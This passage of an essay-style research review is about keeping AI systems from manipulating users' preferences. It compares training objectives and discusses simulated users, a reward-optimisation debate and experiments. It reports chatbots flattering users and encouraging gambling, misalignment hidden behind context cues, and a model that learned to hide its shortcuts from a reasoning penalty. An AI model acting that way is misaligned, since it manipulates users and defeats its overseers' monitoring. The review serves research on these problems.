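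The penalised recommender optimised the model's estimate of all three parts, and that estimate wasn't too high. But the recommender could choose among only six kinds of slate, so it had little opportunity to find errors in the model. A chatbot that can write any sentence has far more opportunity to find them.

### Simulated users and real ones

Language models are an obvious candidate for the user model, since they can simulate many kinds of people without a history of clicks. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models predicted each person's later view from the same comments and the person's starting view, background and personality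 scores.

On a five-point scale, the models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90. Predicting that nobody would change their view might also have been fairly accurate, because people often kept their original view. The models predicted more frequent but smaller changes than people made. Their rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to people's rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. Wording also affected some models more than it affected people. Gemini 3 Flash predicted that support for basic income would fall by 0.54 points when the survey statement favored it and by 0.05 points when the statement opposed it. Support actually fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points.

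All six models failed when they also had to guess the starting views. An agent in training may interact with a simulated user for many steps, and each prediction after the first builds on the previous one. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate, although their experiment covered only one step.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve language models to repeat an experiment in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. The highest correlation between a model's initial ratings and people's was 0.31, and the changes the models predicted correlated only weakly with real ones. Most of the models also conformed too readily. The correlation between distance from the group and later change was about 0.33 for people, but averaged 0.47 for the six models without step-by-step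 reasoning. An assistant trained on users simulated by such models could learn to rely on social pressure more than real people's reactions would justify.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found a related fault in simulated shoppers, whose willingness does not decline in the cases where real customers' willingness does. A recommender trained on users like these might never encounter the loss of trust that would discourage clickbait.

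Some results are more encouraging. Proma and colleagues cite a study in which simulations of 1,000 people, built from interviews, reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Pohl and colleagues cite a large replication in which language models reproduced the main effects of psychology and management experiments but exaggerated their size. But these studies concern stable answers and group averages, whereas the penalty requires predicting how individuals change. Larger models in the same family generally made smaller errors in Pohl and colleagues' tests, so future simulators may do better.

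### The dual-use worry

A manipulator could also use a good model of preference change, by rewarding the shifts that a cautious designer penalises. In the recommender experiment, the unpenalised recommender trained only on the learned model achieved engagement of 6.40 with the true simulated users. The myopic recommender achieved 5.71, and the long-horizon recommender trained directly on those users achieved 7.49. The learned model was therefore good enough for a recommender trained on it to steer users it had never interacted with.

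In their paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues reply that targeted influence is already easy. A company can reward a system for the result it wants, such as a purchase, and many do. They argue that preventing influence that arises as an unwanted side effect is much harder and requires an explicit model of preference change. Ignoring such change doesn't stop systems from causing it. They compare ignoring it to trying to make a system fair by withholding sensitive information.

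The reply is convincing for that paper, which offers a formal framework and small examples. It is less convincing for a trained user model, because a company could use one to test many forms of influence privately, without users who might complain or a live experiment that outsiders might discover. But a manipulator needs to know less about people than a cautious designer does. The manipulator can tell from sales figures whether a tactic worked, and needn't care whether it changed people's tastes, beliefs or moods. The designer has to estimate what people would otherwise have wanted, which sales figures don't record. Where companies can already experiment freely on their users, withholding these models would probably hinder efforts to protect users more than efforts to manipulate them.

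## Which good influence each method forbids

Most of these methods react to a change in a person, or to how it came about, and ignore whether it was good. They therefore restrict helpful influence along with harmful influence, but to different degrees. Consider four AI systems:

- A tutor is preparing Maya for a physics exam and could teach in a way that makes her love the subject.
- A therapist has a client, Leo, who wants to gamble and doesn't want to stop. It could help him lose the wish, and he would be glad afterwards.
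- An assistant could tell Alice, who drinks celery juice for her migraines, that the juice doesn't prevent them.
- A coach could help Omar lose his craving for late-night snacks, as he has asked it to do.

In the table, "permitted" means the system can raise its score by causing the change. "Side effect only" means the change itself does not affect the score. "Discouraged" means the change lowers the score, though other gains may outweigh the loss. "Ruled out" means the method allows no policy that causes the change.

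| Method | Maya's interest | Leo's wish | Alice's belief | Omar's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Permitted if it helps her pass | Discouraged | Permitted if the score counts migraines, discouraged if it counts juice | Permitted |
| Preferences the person would have had alone | Permitted if it helps her pass | Discouraged, unless he would have lost the wish anyway | As above | Permitted |
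| Path-specific objective | Side effect only | Side effect only | Side effect only | Side effect only |
| Penalty on predicted shifts | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Natural-evolution constraint | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| User's approval in advance | Permitted if she likes the idea | Discouraged | Permitted if she wants to know | Permitted |
| User's rating in hindsight | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
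| Outside judge | Permitted if the judge approves | Permitted if the judge approves | Permitted if the judge approves | Permitted if the judge approves |

Maya's exam shows how the rows differ. Suppose drills would add 5 marks, while lively lessons would add 4 marks directly and 3 more by interesting Maya enough that she studies in her free time. A tutor that judges by her present wish to pass counts all 7 marks, so it chooses lively lessons and awakens her interest as a means to a better result. A path-specific tutor that treats her interests as delicate counts only the 4 direct marks and chooses drills. If lively lessons added 6 marks directly, it would choose them, and her interest would grow as a side effect.

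A penalty for changing a student's tastes can rule out even lively physics lessons. These lessons add 6 marks directly and 3 through her interest, for a total of 9, but a penalty of more than 4 for the change in her tastes makes drills the better choice. The natural-evolution constraint forbids both lively lessons and drills, because learning physics changes her beliefs.

The verdicts in Omar's column assume the designer records what Omar asked for. If the system infers his preferences from his shopping instead, those preferences will include snacks, and scoring by them will discourage the change he requested. A path-specific coach can leave snacks off his shopping list, since that works without changing what he wants, but it has no incentive to help him lose the craving.

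Leo's case is harder because he doesn't want the change until it has happened. Requiring his approval in advance would block the therapy. Using his rating in hindsight would reward it, but hindsight ratings would equally reward converting Bob to conspiracy theories. A doctor could approve Leo's treatment instead, but then the doctor's view of what is good for Leo replaces Leo's own.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

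Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) measured a case much like Alice's in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to persuade them that it was unfounded. The control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations averaged about eight minutes.

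In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (1.15 standard deviations). More than a quarter of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points (0.79 standard deviations). Belief among the first study's participants did not rebound significantly after ten days or two months. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

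A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the approach also works on beliefs tied to a long-standing prejudice.

The natural-evolution constraint would forbid these conversations, since the control group's beliefs hardly changed. A penalty on every change of belief would count them as a large harm. A path-specific objective that treated beliefs as delicate would not reward the AI for correcting them, but this may matter less than it seems. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the conversations still worked when researchers told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, and when they disclosed its persuasive goal. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade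 people without factual evidence and arguments. A system rewarded for accurate, relevant answers could therefore correct many false beliefs without being rewarded for the corrections themselves. Leo's therapist can't rely on this to the same extent, because facts about gambling may not change what Leo wants.

The same kind of conversation can also do harm. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A rule based only on how far beliefs move would treat both conversations alike. A measure of how far beliefs are from the truth, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used to train their house seller, would distinguish them, but no such standard exists for whether Maya should love physics.

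### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that permits influence when all of a person's possible selves would accept the result. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the preferences θ score every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ that some policy could bring about.

The policy must be at least as good as an inactive system when judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Inaction always passes this test, so the designer also needs a way to select something better. The full objective, ParetoUD, selects a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. One policy improves on another if it is at least as good under every θ and strictly better under at least one.

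Over three steps, Bob's two selves score his recommender as follows:

| Policy | Score by original preferences | Score by altered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 |
| Show conspiracy theories once | −80 | −100 |
| Show them every time | −300 | 300 |

The original Bob gives a score below 30 to every policy that shows him a conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes. This seems right for Bob. But Diana's tired self gives the same scores, so her personal trainer may never nudge her to exercise, no matter how glad she would be afterwards.

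The objective does permit some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The objective therefore permits either career, and the system may choose between them arbitrarily. It doesn't have to compare one self's points with another's, but its choice still determines whether Taylor becomes a cook or a teacher.

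Even requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree can permit questionable influence. In the earlier example of a man who drinks too little water, ParetoUD favours making him anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more, because each of his possible selves prefers him to drink two units rather than one. None of their scores compares a calm life with an anxious one, because the worry is part of the self doing the scoring.

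In practice, the veto would probably block far too much. Omar's request doesn't override it if, when he craves a snack at midnight, he objects to losing the craving. The test also covers states of mind that only the system could produce. If Leo's therapist could turn him into a fanatical gambler, that version of Leo could veto the treatment. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule would often recommend inaction in real use. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too restrictive, but suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

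### Choosing which self to serve

A designer who rejects the veto can choose one set of preferences, θ*, and use it to score every step:

R(a_0; θ*) + R(a_1; θ*) + R(a_2; θ*) + …, with H terms in all.

Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. A designer could serve the energised Diana, the original Bob and the Leo who no longer wants to gamble, and get an acceptable result in all three cases. The preferences needn't be ones the person has ever held. Carroll and colleagues include under this objective Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

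The objective permits as much good influence as the designer can recognise, but it leaves the designer to decide what counts as good. It can also fail when θ* looks sensible, because the system may then move the person away from θ*, as with Derek's dream of poetry. In the clickbait example, the obvious choice is to serve the user who still trusts the service, but this leads to endless clickbait, which destroys that trust. Serving the disillusioned user leads to news instead.

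### Preferences about one's own preferences

Some people have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and regret disliking it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system has to learn these meta-preferences to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They criticise the methods that freeze preferences, penalise shifts or cut causal paths for ignoring this information.

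They distinguish three things a designer might ask about:

- **Present preferences.** Someone may disapprove of a guilty pleasure and still have no wish to lose it.
- **Future preferences.** One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Omar's request to his coach is of this kind.
- **Ways of changing.** People may welcome change through study or experience but object to the same change if someone else engineers it.

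This information could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their scores are identical. The tired Diana may not want a nudge but still wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. They suggest letting each self score changes in preferences as well as the agent's actions.

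Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before showing content that would change someone's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it infers from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, they could reply that the interest was a passing whim. But to ask for meaningful consent, the system has to predict how the content would change the person, which requires a user model that is hard to build. Maya may also have no opinion on whether she should love physics, because she has never considered it.

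Meta-preferences also give a manipulator a new target. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change what people want to want, and then change their preferences in ways they would appear to endorse. They think meta-preferences are harder to shift than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both. A designer could remove this incentive by scoring the recommender on the meta-preferences people held beforehand. But people also change their minds about who they want to be, so this would bring back lock-in at the level of meta-preferences.

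### Several limits at once

Kanwal and Tran use the word "meta-preferences" for limits on how a system may change people. Their proposed system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy a set of constraints. One is the limit on distance from a baseline described earlier. Three others also have explicit formulas:

- **Inner coherence.** Conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
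- **Reflective endorsement.** The person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their final preferences, must stay below a limit.
- **Epistemic integrity.** For every belief that shapes the person's preferences, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next.

A fifth principle, which they leave less formal, tells the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

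One constraint can get right a case that another gets wrong. Bob's conversion satisfies reflective endorsement, since he ends up content, but it violates epistemic integrity because the theories are false. Correcting Alice's belief satisfies epistemic integrity. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. Suppose Maya's interest in physics would stay at 2 out of 10 without a tutor, rise to 6 with a human tutor and rise to 7 with the AI tutor. The AI's influence is 1 measured against the human tutor and 5 measured against no tutor, so a modest limit would permit the lessons under Kanwal and Tran's baseline.

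Leo's case remains a problem because, as Kanwal and Tran admit, comparing a person with how they would have developed without intervention works poorly for addiction, where that development is itself the harm. They haven't tested the framework, and they leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set each limit. The choice of limit matters because a strict one could forbid Leo's therapy and a loose one could allow a good deal of manipulation.

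### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for eight objectives. The table shows what happens to three of their characters: Bob, starting with his original preferences; Derek, starting with his ambition; and Diana, starting tired.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converted | Left alone | Nudged |
| Final reward | Converted | Made a poet | Nudged |
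| Initial reward | Left alone | Made a poet | Left alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Left alone | Made a poet | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Left alone | Made a poet | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |

Bob and Diana get matching results under the first seven objectives when their scores are the same. Only privileged reward can treat them differently, and only because the designer decides whose preferences count in each case.

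Carroll and colleagues conclude that six of the eight objectives risk undesirable influence and that the other two, the constrained objective and ParetoUD, are too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users or rule out a better objective. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct objective exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count when a person's preferences change, and AI systems might learn to do the same.

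### Is the loss worth accepting?

The main argument for a strict method is that without one, someone has to decide which influence is good, and the company that builds the system often profits from the answer. Carroll and colleagues note that economic incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. If a company may reward its recommender for beneficial changes, it has a reason to classify profitable changes as beneficial. A strict method also avoids ranking people's preferences, which Farquhar and colleagues warn against. People can still find new interests through teachers and friends, and under a path-specific objective they can also find them through the AI system, as long as the system isn't aiming at that result.

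The argument against is that some systems exist to influence people, such as the tutors and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues give as examples. A therapy chatbot trained with a path-specific objective would gain nothing from changing Leo's wishes, so it would have little reason to learn how to treat him. Leaving people alone isn't neutral either, because the casino will keep trying to influence Leo even if the chatbot doesn't. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health services shape preferences on purpose, and that most people accept this as part of what these institutions do.

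Neither argument is decisive for every system. Nobody asks a news feed to change their politics, so users lose little if a method removes its incentive to do so. Omar did ask to be changed, so a method that prevents this denies him something a human coach would provide. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence. By that standard, Leo's therapist needs the strongest safeguards of the four, because it aims at the deepest change and can't rely on his consent.

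## Whether a safe objective produces a system that does not manipulate

Nina's assistant and Bob's recommender always choose the best policy for their objective, but a system that developers have trained may not. To conclude that a trained system won't manipulate people, one needs four separate claims:

- No policy that is optimal under the objective changes a person as a means to a higher score.
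- Training produces such a policy, or one close enough to share this property.
- The system behaves the same way in situations that training didn't cover.
- The changes it causes in people as side effects do no harm.

Causal diagrams support only the claim about optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues describe their focus as "solely on outer alignment", which concerns the training objective, rather than inner alignment, which concerns what the trained model comes to pursue. They also model an agent that learns while it acts in the real world, whereas many developers gather data first and train on it later. They expect many of their results to carry over to that case but leave the details to future work.

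Within those limits the guarantee is strong, because it doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable. But it applies only to an agent that is optimal for the redesigned objective. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the right diagram for judging an agent's incentives is the one under which that agent is optimal. If training produces a recommender that pursues real clicks, the diagram without the dangerous path doesn't describe its incentives.

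### What training does to a habit

Suppose a chatbot answers every question with either a flattering reply or a plain one, and flatters with probability p. Let r_F and r_P be the average scores of the two kinds of reply, and α the step size. Policy-gradient training then changes the log-odds of flattery, on average, by

α p(1 − p)(r_F − r_P)

at each update. If users' ratings favour flattery by one point and α is 0.1, a chatbot that starts out flattering 30% of the time reaches 90% after about 170 average updates. If it starts at one in a thousand, it takes about 10,000 updates to reach 50%. The pressure is weak while flattery is rare, but it always pushes the same way.

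The best argument for incentive design comes from the experiments with simulated users, in which a few rounds of training on thumbs-up ratings were enough to turn an ordinary chat model into one that encouraged gambling. An objective that gives the same score to a reply that encourages gambling and one that doesn't removes the pressure to encourage it.

A safe objective doesn't remove a habit the chatbot already has. When r_F equals r_P, the average training update is zero, and a chatbot that flatters 30% of the time continues to do so. Training reduces flattery only if flattery lowers the chatbot's score. If it lowers the score by 0.2 points, the rate falls from 30% to 10% in about 480 updates. Manipulation does lower the score under some of the redesigned objectives, as when Nina's assistant loses 4 points by neglecting the weeding to work on her tastes, but a single flattering sentence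 may not lower it at all.

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of human writing, some of it persuasive, so they acquire many habits and skills before anyone trains them on a particular objective. Costello and colleagues got GPT-4 Turbo to change people's minds about conspiracy theories just by instructing it to, without training it for that task.

### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

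Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that researchers shouldn't expect trained systems to pursue reward as their main goal, though Turner thinks generally intelligent ones will value it to a lesser degree. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and throw it away. If the robot later discovers that the button produces reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any computation about getting reward.

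Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Reinforcement learning has been proved to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as thorough exploration. Turner argues that if the proofs applied to humans, learning would force people to cross the world for cocaine they had never tried. Selecting for high reward also doesn't guarantee a system that wants reward, because it selects equally for systems that want something else that always accompanies reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things.

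Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead work out how to build good thinking into the agent. If Turner is right, much of the work on incentives addresses the wrong problem.

In the comments, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to do the task, so training will tend to select for systems that aim for reward. He thinks incomplete exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, gives the example of human feedback, where a system can almost always score slightly higher by working out which action will get the highest rating.

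Steven Byrnes takes a position in between. Early in training, when doing the task also brings reward, an agent might come to want the task, the reward, or both. If it ends up wanting the task and understands its own situation, it may avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward instead. Byrnes claims only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Richard Ngo had reached a view similar to Turner's but thinks Turner's essay states it far too strongly.

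Turner has since limited the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient algorithms, and the essay says that starting from a pretrained language model affects the argument in ways Turner hadn't yet analysed. The scope is still disputed. A later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones.

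I think the disagreement matters less for manipulation than it first appears. In Turner's account, a chatbot that flatters and gets a high rating becomes more likely to flatter, whether or not it has any concept of a rating. In Christiano's, it flatters because it predicts that flattery will get a high rating. In both accounts, training on ratings teaches flattery, and switching to an objective that doesn't reward flattery stops this.

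The two accounts differ about what happens when circumstances change. A chatbot that flatters out of habit would keep flattering users who can't rate it, while one that pursues ratings would stop. The one that pursues ratings might also find ways to win them that it never tried in training. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that safe objectives are enough, but a weaker reason to stop designing them.

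### When the situation changes

A system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which by default lies at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on this version learned to run to the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it but still played the game competently. Agents trained with the coin in many different places learned to collect it.

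Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test of intention to this case. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the default agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. Nobody could have discovered this from its training scores, because reaching the end and getting the coin always happened together.

A chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose its objective gives it no reason to manipulate anyone, but all the users in its training data who receive frank advice happen to write formally. It may learn to be frank with people who write formally and continue to treat everyone else as it did before.

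Behavior learned in earlier training can also survive later training and reappear only in certain contexts. Earlier research found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations to see whether this would prevent the problem. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the misaligned answers.

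| Share of insecure code in training | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Plain question | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Plain question | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 90% | Answer as a Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models looked almost harmless when asked plain questions. They misbehaved again when asked to format their answers like code, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. Some misbehaviour remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data, or when the researchers trained the models on 10,000 good conversations afterwards.

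The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. This prevented misbehaviour on plain questions, but prompts similar in form to the original instruction brought it back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the technique in training production models,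 and that its researchers had found context-dependent misbehaviour in a model given further training on human feedback.

These experiments trained models on fixed examples rather than rewards, and they measured misconduct in general rather than attempts to change what people want. The interventions also often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But the experiments suggest that if a company first trains a chatbot on user ratings and later switches to a safer objective, the chatbot might pass the usual tests and still flatter people in conversations that resemble the earlier training.

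### Steering people for another reason

Even if training works perfectly and the system behaves the same everywhere, it can still change people systematically through actions it chooses for some other reason. The mobile game that sells players an overpriced mace shows how small that reason can be.

Suppose a player spends $5 after losing to an opponent with a longsword and $20 after losing to one with a mace. The data can't show how much of the extra $15 comes from the player's higher opinion of maces and how much from new skill with them. Let w be the share of that $15 that the system's predictor attributes to skill. Every value of w from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

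The redesigned system predicts spending as though the player's opinion hadn't changed. It therefore predicts $5 after a longsword and 5 + 15w dollars after a mace. If w is zero, it has no incentive to choose the mace. If w is only 0.1, it predicts $6.50 after a mace. The redesign has then cut the predicted gain from choosing the mace from $15 to $1.50, but the system still chooses the mace for every player, as the ordinary system would.

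The smaller gain still matters, because designers can stop the redesigned system from choosing mismatched games by adding any cost of more than $1.50 to them, while the ordinary system needs a cost of more than $15. But without such a cost, players' opinions move just as far as they would under deliberate manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and consider them an important subject for future work. They suggest that agents trained on path-specific objectives could help researchers study them. These effects are different from drift that occurs whatever the system recommends, as with the simulated news readers who came to like whatever they saw.

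### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Developers could look for any remaining manipulation and penalise it, but the system may learn to hide the signs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety documentation. The training run was small and not part of any production model. By the end, words about such shortcuts were 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts had increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

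If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone judging the model by its wording would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway.

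Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same problem can affect actions. When a judge vetoed false claims about bookings, the booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

An objective that gives no incentive to manipulate has an advantage over a penalty for manipulation. It doesn't depend on detecting manipulation, so it doesn't reward a system for avoiding detection. The advantage shrinks if developers also train against a detector. They can avoid this by using the detector only to measure the system's behaviour, but they then have to decide what to do when it detects manipulation.

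### What tests of current models measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It assesses the model against capability thresholds and includes testing by outsiders. It assesses the model's alignment separately, in a section on loss of control. Classing manipulation as misuse makes sense if the main concern is that someone could use the model to manipulate others. Chen and colleagues address a similar concern in their comparison of seven models' political persuasiveness.

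A model that does well on such tests can persuade people when told to. The tests don't show whether it would try to change people unprompted, or whether its training objective made this more likely. Other tests come closer to measuring inclination. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading, but neither finding concerns its influence on users.

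One of Ward and colleagues' trials shows how a test could detect steering. They told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to make the user say "monkey". By fixing one outcome at a time, a tester can find what a model is steering towards, including the intermediate steps. The test is less reliable when the added sentence gives the model other information, as in the trial with the instructions for explosives.

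### An experiment on the objective

To find out how the objective affects manipulation, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model with the same simulated users, topics and number of updates. Simulated users whose views respond to the conversation would score the ordinary copies, while versions of the same users with fixed views would score the incentive-free copies. Other copies would receive no further training, to show which behavior comes from pretraining. The closest existing study is Liang and colleagues' comparison of shopping assistants, but it held the shoppers' requirements fixed.

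The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to the models and survey their views before the conversations, afterwards and some weeks later. Some conversations would cover topics absent from training, and some would contain cues from earlier stages of training. In others, the researchers would tell the model that the user's rating was already final. If the steering stopped, the model had probably been doing it for the rating, whereas if it continued, a habit or a side effect would be more likely. The researchers should not use any of these measurements in training.

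| What the incentive-free copies do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Steer people less than the ordinary copies, but as much as the untrained ones | The objective removed the pressure and left existing habits alone |
| Steer people less than the untrained copies | Steering cost points during training |
| Steer people as much as the ordinary copies | A proxy carries the incentive, or the changes are side effects |
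| Steer people only on new topics or near old cues | The trained behaviour didn't carry over |

Detecting small effects would require many volunteers. With the precision Velez and colleagues achieved in their chatbot study, an experiment would need roughly 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. It would need roughly 5,500 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.034, the size their hidden instruction produced.

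The researchers would also have to train several models under each objective, because two runs of the same training can produce different models. Dubiński and colleagues trained between three and six models for each mixture of insecure code and good conversations. On some questions, misbehaviour peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, but the average across all eight questions hid this pattern. If the researchers compared only one ordinary model with one incentive-free model, using a single average score, they could easily mistake an accident of training for an effect of the objective.
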